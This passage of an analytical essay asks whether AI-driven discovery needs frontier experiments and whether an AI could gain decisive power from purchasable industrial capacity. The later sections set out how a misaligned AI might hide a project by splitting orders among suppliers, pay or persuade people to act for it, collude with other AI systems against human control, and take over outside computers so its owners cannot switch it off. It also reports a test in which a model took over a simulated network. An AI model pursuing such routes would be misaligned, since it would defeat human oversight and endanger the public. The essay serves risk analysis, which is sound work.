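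The electron experiment took over 20 years and set a world record for precision. Rescher counts exactness of measurement as part of an instrument's level, so the experiment was a frontier one despite its small size. It shows that frontier equipment can be small, which is evidence against ever-rising costs but not against saturation. An unexpected value of g would suggest that something was missing from the theory, but physicists would still need a collider's high energies to produce a heavy new particle and study it directly.

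Precision in one laboratory may also depend on work in another. To predict g, theorists need to know the strength of the electromagnetic force, and as of 2025 other experiments had not measured it accurately enough for theorists to take full advantage of the Harvard group's method.

### What AlphaFold's data cost

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and held about 170,000 measured structures by 2020.

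Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. At that price, the archive's structures would have cost $17 billion. AlphaFold's final training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which would have cost less than $200,000 to rent. The data therefore cost at least 85,000 times as much as the run, though the run's price excludes researchers' salaries and failed versions. Many crystallographers also relied on synchrotrons, stadium-sized accelerators that produce intense X-rays and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

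The measured protein structures were expensive to produce, but anyone can now download them for free, along with AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins. Measuring that many at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion. The predictions are not a full substitute for measurements, since AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those that change shape as they work. But they are often good enough for a biologist to decide which experiment to do next.

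The archive of protein structures was unusually well suited to AI, and few other fields have one like it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, repeat DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis's three conditions for a problem that AI can help solve. The problem should have too many possible answers to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a good enough simulation to learn from. Protein folding met all three because biologists had spent fifty years measuring structures in a standard form and sharing them.

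### What the results of 2026 needed

Several discoveries that AI made in 2026 needed no laboratory. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. Experts had been examining HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage fees, roughly the price of one protein structure. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

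The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. If breaking a signature scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the exponent leaves 2⁶⁴. A machine that performs a trillion steps a second would need about seven months for 2⁶⁴ steps, but far longer than the age of the universe for 2¹²⁸. The model worked from HAWK's published design, which anyone could have read.

Mathematical proofs need even less data. In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, was ready the next day. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations have no efficient shortcut. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime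 numbers, appeared the same month.

Once a proof exists, people may find a simpler one. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a well-known logic problem cannot be solved much faster than by brute force. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

The AI models behind these results were frontier equipment. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the $100,000 fee covered use of the model but not the full cost of training it. If open-weight models continue to follow within months, however, many more people will soon be able to do similar work on rented computers.

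In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed proteins to attach to five targets, with some help from specialised biology models. Researchers had to make and test the proteins in a laboratory, where about 11 per cent bound to their targets.

Agrawal and colleagues reason that if each design succeeds with probability γ, a researcher has to test 1/γ designs on average to find one that works. At the 11 per cent success rate, that is about nine. At a hypothetical $200 a test, a success would cost around $1,800, and testing 20 designs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁰). This assumes that all targets are equally easy, but in practice the successes may cluster on a few.

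Since γ cannot exceed 1, a perfect designer would need one test instead of nine, and further savings would have to come from cheaper or faster testing. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, because a protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

Commercial laboratories make proteins to order and measure whether they bind, using machines that do not have to reach new temperatures or energies. The new step was choosing which proteins to make. A chain of 100 amino acids can have 20¹⁰⁰ different sequences, too many for any laboratory to search blindly.

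### How Rescher could reply

Rescher's thesis concerns empirical natural science, so the proofs and probably the attack on HAWK fall outside it. The work on AlphaFold and the Hubble archive used data that other people had collected at great expense, often at what was then the frontier. Rescher could add that an archive, like an instrument, contains a limited number of findings, so these sources will eventually run out too. His thesis is also about major findings, so the discovery of a useful treatment for cold fingers is consistent with it.

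These are fair replies, but they make the thesis less useful for predicting what research will cost. Later researchers do not have to pay for old data again, and if cheap computing can raise the level of equipment, reaching a new level does not always take more money. It is also hard to decide in advance which findings count as major. If every surprising result from old equipment turns out on inspection to be minor or to involve some new technique, the thesis has no counterexamples, but it also has very little content.

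The case for new equipment is strongest where an effect is too faint or too rare for existing machines to detect. Finding unused connections between existing results would not have let astronomers see the inside of a quasar with the telescopes of 1960. The evidence from Harwit and Krauss also suggests that the easiest findings with a new instrument are made quickly, so there is reason to doubt that an old one will yield many more of the same sort. Finding what others missed probably takes a different question, a technique from another field or a much larger search.

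### Thought, measurement and new conditions

Whether a problem needs frontier equipment depends on what researchers still lack. They can prove a conjecture, find a flaw in a published cipher or notice that two groups of papers fit together by thought alone, without new observations. Discoveries of this type, such as Penrose's, made up only 6 per cent of Krauss's sample. That share reflects what people managed with the time and attention they had, so it may be a poor guide to what a faster or more patient thinker could do.

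For many other problems, researchers lack a measurement that existing equipment could make. Someone has to test the designed protein, give patients the fish oil, or make the promising material and heat it. Better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed, but each test still takes time. Even with inexpensive, ordinary equipment, a binding test might take days, and a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia could take many years.

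Some questions need conditions that no existing machine can create. If a particle is too heavy for the Large Hadron Collider to produce, better knowledge will not change that. Precise measurements, such as those of the electron's magnetic moment, may reveal the particle's indirect effects, but only if those effects are large enough to detect and theorists can calculate what to expect.

The answer varies by field. Agrawal and colleagues contrast data-rich biology with physics, which they call "anomaly-sparse". A biologist can draw on millions of sequences and structures and order a routine test of a new idea. In fundamental physics, existing theories account for nearly every measurement, so a theorist has few unexplained results to work from and can invent many theories that fit the available data equally well.

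Agrawal and colleagues divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. Their formula for scientific productivity multiplies the four:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

where α, β, γ and δ measure how productive a team is at each stage. If AI made a team ten times better at having ideas and nothing else changed, its output would rise tenfold. That seems too generous for a field in which every idea has to wait for the same telescope. It is more realistic in biology, where many laboratories can run tests in parallel, and it hardly matters in mathematics, where a computer can do the checking.

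They also assume that human judgement will remain indispensable for some of this work, probably for about a decade. They wrote in March 2026, and the proofs from that autumn suggest the assumption was already too cautious for mathematics. Those proofs are weaker evidence about judgement in fields where a computer cannot check the answer.

It can be hard to tell in advance which of these things a problem lacks. Making a free sheet of carbon one atom thick required adhesive tape and a wafer with the right thickness of oxide. Before 2004, many physicists believed such a sheet would be too unstable to exist, and they would probably have said that making one required conditions nobody could create.

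## What could an AI gain from cheap, established capacity?

The tape and wafers behind graphene were ordinary goods. An AI with money could buy ordinary goods too, along with laboratory services, factory time and rented computers. People disagree about how much power it could gain that way. The sceptics' case fits into a short argument:

1. To gain decisive power, an AI would need technology that nobody else has.
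2. Developing such technology takes frontier experiments.
3. Frontier experiments are slow, expensive and hard to hide.
4. So an AI could not gain decisive power quickly, cheaply or in secret.

### Why thinking might not be enough

*Thinkism*, a 2008 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his site The Technium, contains much of the second and third premises. "Thinkism" is Kelly's word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without experiments. Kelly argued that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading everything published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. He also argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

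Kelly rejects a scenario quoted in the essay, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders some from commercial laboratories, and has a working nanotechnology device when the parcels arrive two days later. This AI relies on established capacity for all its manufacturing, but Kelly doubts it could know what to order. AlphaFold has since shown that the first step was possible. But most newly designed proteins still fail their first test, so a device made of many untested parts would probably not work on the first try.

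Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei accepts part of Kelly's argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve: the slowness of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. He expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because an AI could invent faster experimental methods or help build missing instruments. The limits set by people differ in that they restrain only an AI that respects them or that others can force to comply.

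Amodei also thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Delays like this count against the second premise, because researchers lacked an idea, not a more powerful machine.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt, one that has little to do with frontier experiments. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, at the end of a long chain of steps, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from developing it into products and spreading those products through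 society. Cheap equipment speeds up only some of this process. A factory for hire still has managers, customers and regulators, all of whom can cause delays.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly or face strict speed limits. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raised a narrower objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. She argued that the most cautious professions determine how long AI takes to reach every job, but the danger depends on where the first explosive consequences appear. People who use AI illegally do not wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan still expected the wider effects to build up gradually over decades.

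### Power without an invention

A critic of the sceptical argument could reject its second premise by arguing that an AI could develop new technology from equipment already on sale. A critic could also reject the first premise, since armies have often won with more of the same weapons their enemies had.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to threaten civilisation. Human-like skills would be enough if the systems wanted to disempower people and were about as numerous as humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with an internet connection would not need hands of its own, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

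Such an AI could also combine services in ways nobody had thought of. Suppose it wants a few hundred sensors of a new kind. It could design them on a rented computer, buy space on a shared chip run, have a contract laboratory test the first batch and pay an assembly firm to build the rest. Each supplier has the tacit knowledge for its step, so the AI does not have to acquire it. Each would also see only one part of the project, which would make the project less visible than a new laboratory.

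The AI would still have to make the parts work together. It could not buy experience with a combination that has never existed, and a fault might lie in any of the four suppliers' work. The reply to the second premise is therefore more convincing for small electronic devices, where several failed versions cost little, than for new types of engine or medicine, which cost much more to test.

### Harm, wealth and decisive power

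Cheap capacity could help an AI do harm, grow richer or overpower everyone else, but it helps much more with some of these than with others.

An AI can do serious harm if it finds one badly defended target. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Breaking into a real company with an alert security team could cost far more. But when attempts are this cheap, an AI can afford to fail many times. At $168 per attempt, if one attempt in fifty succeeded, each success would cost $8,400 on average.

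To grow richer, an AI has to sell something for more than it costs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and so pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. But Narayanan points out that businesses succeed by having an advantage over competitors, and if every company can run the same AI, none of them gains an advantage from it. Prices would then fall towards costs, as they did for fibre lasers, and customers would receive most of the benefit. An AI could still earn enough to keep running in such a market, but it would be hard for it to get rich.

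Decisive power is even harder to gain, because it depends on how strong everyone else is. An AI that became a thousand times richer would gain no power over others if they also became a thousand times richer.

### Turning car factories over to robots

The most detailed case for gaining power from existing industry is about robots, and comes from Davidson and Hadshar (2025). In *The Industrial Explosion*, they argue that once robots can make more robots, a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. They also think many of the ways an AI could overthrow humanity depend on control of new physical infrastructure. They expect robot makers to start by taking over existing factories, and cite Benjamin Todd's estimate of how this might work.

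Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), starts from the 90 million cars that the world makes each year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. Todd assumes that factories could turn half of this capacity over to humanoid robots weighing 80 kilograms:

135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that the industry might reach that level in under five years, since car companies switched to tanks and aircraft within a few years in the Second World War. He also applies Wright's law to the price. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each when the world made perhaps 10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if the price fell 20 per cent with each doubling, it would drop to about $10,000.

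Weight may be a poor guide to what a factory can make, because a robot has many small joints that somebody has to assemble and test. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, used floor space instead and estimated that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, based on 60 per cent of one manufacturer's target. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot. By that measure, a converted car factory would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, and converting every car factory in the world would produce about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. But the manufacturer was making no more than 500 robots a year, so the floor-space estimate is uncertain too.

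Components impose a much lower limit at first. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so a robot needs a gearbox called a reducer at each major joint to trade speed for force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, a type suited to joints that carry a lot of weight. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, limits production to the same number. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times current output.

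| What limits production | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Weight of all cars made (Todd) | 840 million |
| Floor space of all car factories | 80 million |
| Reducer output after a 10- to 30-fold increase | 5–15 million |
| Current reducer output | 500,000 |

Making reducers does not require the clean rooms that making chips does, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Car makers also cut gears for transmissions, so some of their plants could presumably help make reducers. But robots with dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers as the basic model.

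Converting a factory takes less time than building up the supply of parts. Ford changed a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. If demand for humanoid robots soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly make 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume that human managers run the expansion. Todd guesses that a superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster.

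Even the low end of Todd's guess would greatly increase production. Denain and Rivière expect production of about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, so reaching 5 to 10 million a year would take a 25- to 50-fold increase in three years. If AI management halved that time, the industry could repeat the increase in the next eighteen months and reach 125 to 500 million a year. Most of the disagreement between the two estimates is therefore about how much AI could speed up building factories and gear-cutting machines, which nobody has measured.

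Converting car factories at this scale would also be expensive. If cars sold for $30,000 each, the world's yearly output would bring in $2.7 trillion. An AI that wanted 1 per cent of that capacity would have to offer its owners more than the $27 billion a year they were already earning from it. In wartime, governments could order car companies to change what they made, but an AI without a government behind it would have to outbid car buyers.

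### Robots that make more robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect large gains even before robots are ready. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise each one in real time. They estimate that this would double the average worker's output, that better management would triple the output of firms, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. Multiplying the three gives a 12-fold increase, which they round to ten.

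This part of the argument depends most directly on established capacity because it needs no new machines. For the same reason, it seems too optimistic. Giving a furnace operator better advice does not make the furnace melt steel twice as fast, and producing ten times as many goods would take far more materials and electricity. The estimate for management comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, which probably also have better equipment, although Davidson and Hadshar tried to allow for this.

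They then estimate how fast a fully automated industry could copy itself, using two methods. The first compares the value of an industry's capital with its yearly output. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second method compares a robot's earnings with its price. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times as long and twice as productively would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it could earn that back in five months.

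That price is based on the robot's maker renting factory space from an owner who typically recovers the cost of building it over many years. Suppose $10,000 of the price pays for a factory with a ten-year life. If robot makers fill all the existing factories and want to double production every year, each new factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of ten. This raises the $10,000 to $100,000 and the cost of the robot to $190,000. Established capacity is cheap to rent partly because somebody built it earlier and expects to keep using it, and this saving disappears once growth requires new buildings.

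Davidson and Hadshar allow for this and estimate a doubling time of about a year, though elsewhere they conclude that "a few years" is likely. Binder got a similar answer with a different method. He took US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced the workers with robots and computers, and calculated the maximum growth rate of such an economy. With every spare resource going into growth, output doubled about once a year. It still doubled in well under two years when he included construction delays, and in 20 months if people consumed half the output.

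Binder's model uses only the production methods of 2017, so if it is roughly right, an actor could gain an overwhelming industrial lead without any new science. But the model starts with AI that can do all human work and robots that can replace human labour. Today's economy has few such robots, and Binder estimates that the economy's total output would take several years to double for the first time.

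### Could rivals buy the same things?

If an AI can buy something at an ordinary price, so can its rivals. Better and cheaper tools also help those with the largest budgets, as Pilz and colleagues argued. An AI would therefore need some other advantage, most obviously an earlier start.

In an economy that doubles every year, Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the production. Whether that is decisive depends on how much the leader started with. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and a simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose an actor begins with a share s of the world's industrial capacity and doubles it every year while everyone else stands still. It matches all the others combined after L years, where

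L = log₂((1 − s)/s)

| Starting share of world capacity | Head start needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years |
| 0.01% | 13.3 years |

A large country might get far enough ahead in two years. An AI that started with one ten-thousandth of the world's industry would need its rivals to do nothing for 13 years, although they could copy its methods once they saw its factories growing. Matching everyone else's industry is only a rough measure of decisive power, because nuclear weapons can deter a much richer opponent.

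The objection is weaker if the rivals themselves depend on AI. Cotra expects that companies may eventually have to let AI make their main decisions because their competitors do. She also worries that misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, might cooperate against human control. In that case, apparent rivals with their own factories could in effect be working together. Nobody knows how likely such cooperation is, but the objection depends on it not happening.

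### When orders get too large

Established capacity is cheap for a buyer who needs only a little of it. An AI that wanted 5,000 humanoids would need 30,000 planetary reducers, which is 1 per cent of the world's yearly output, and its order would hardly affect the price. If it wanted 500,000 humanoids, it would need the world's entire yearly output of reducers.

How far a price rises depends on how readily suppliers make more and other buyers make do with less. Economists measure each response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. For a fairly small increase in demand,

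price rise ≈ extra demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose an AI's orders add 10 per cent to demand for a component. If the two elasticities add up to 0.5 in the first year, the price rises by about 20 per cent. Once new factories open and the elasticities add up to 2, the increase shrinks to 5 per cent.

Binder expects the same pattern across the whole economy. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Mature chips went through this on a small scale in 2026. High prices would slow an AI down but not stop it, because they would draw in new suppliers and bring idle factories back into use. A buyer who moved early could also secure supplies at the old price. But the bidding would favour whoever had the most money, and at first that is unlikely to be an AI working on its own.

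### Waiting for the physical world

Kelly's point about time applies to ordinary equipment as much as to colliders. Cells in a cheap dish grow no faster than cells in an expensive one. If waiting takes up a share w of a project, and an AI does the rest k times as fast as people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/k)

If a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish the project about 3.9 times as fast. Faster thinking alone could not raise this above four times.

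An AI can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments in parallel, which is easier when each one is cheap. Amodei believes that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time. Running experiments in parallel is not possible when each one depends on the result of the one before. Ten such experiments that each last a month will take ten months, no matter how many laboratories the AI can hire.

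Industry also takes time to expand. In Binder's model of today's economy after such an AI arrives, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker estimates that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots would take 10 to 20 years. This estimate differs from Todd's five years mainly over whether converted factories and AI management could shorten the time a new industry usually takes to grow.

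Slow progress could still lead to decisive power, since an actor with a lasting lead could take ten years to use it. But slow progress also gives everyone else time to notice and respond, so an AI with a slow plan would need either to keep it secret or to get permission.

### Who would notice?

Sellers can refuse customers, and governments can require sellers to check who is buying. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan suggests screening purchases of materials needed to make dangerous biological agents and verifying buyers' identities. He considers this a better way to reduce the risk than pausing AI development, which he thinks is one of the least effective measures.

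Screening works best for products that few people have a good reason to buy. It is much harder for ordinary motors, office space or general-purpose computers, because almost every customer is harmless and an AI buying through a legitimate business might look like any other. The network test suggests that screening is even harder for attacks carried out entirely with software, which require computing time but no physical goods. Companies that rent out computers or models can watch for misuse, but they cannot monitor models that run on other people's machines.

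Large projects are easy to see. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 people to build them. An AI could not hide a project of that size from a government or from people living nearby.

An AI might not need to hide the factories, because they would be legal in most places and very profitable. A government that worried about them would also worry about falling behind. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would move to the next, and that countries would face the same temptation. Watching purchases therefore does more to prevent a secret weapon than to prevent an AI from gaining power openly, with the support of people who profit from its work.

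### The computers an AI needs for itself

The tools an AI uses can be cheap while the AI itself is expensive to run. As with the attack on HAWK, the $168 for the network test did not include the cost of training the model. OpenAI can cut off customers who misuse the model, but that control is lost once open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken months.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the size of the AI population, so it requires more than one session with a model. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 250 million people. This workforce would exist only while somebody supplied a very large number of chips.

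Todd estimated in early 2025 that the AI controlling one robot might cost up to $10 an hour to run, or $88,000 for a year of continuous work. At that rate, a million copies would cost $88 billion a year. Todd expects better methods to cut the cost by about two-thirds each year, which would bring the million-copy total below $10 billion after two years and to about $120 million after six.

By then, though, the copies would be six years out of date. That would not matter much for running a warehouse, but it could make them lose a contest with newer models over money, security or weapons. An AI that wanted to overpower everyone else would have to keep its abilities near the frontier, where training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year.

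This brings back the third premise of the sceptical argument in a different form. An AI might avoid expensive physics experiments and still depend on data centres that cost billions, use as much electricity as a city and belong to a few companies. The owners could switch it off if they found out what it was doing, unless it had already taken over enough computers elsewhere. If the owners were using the AI to gain power, they would have no reason to switch it off and would already have the frontier computing it needed.
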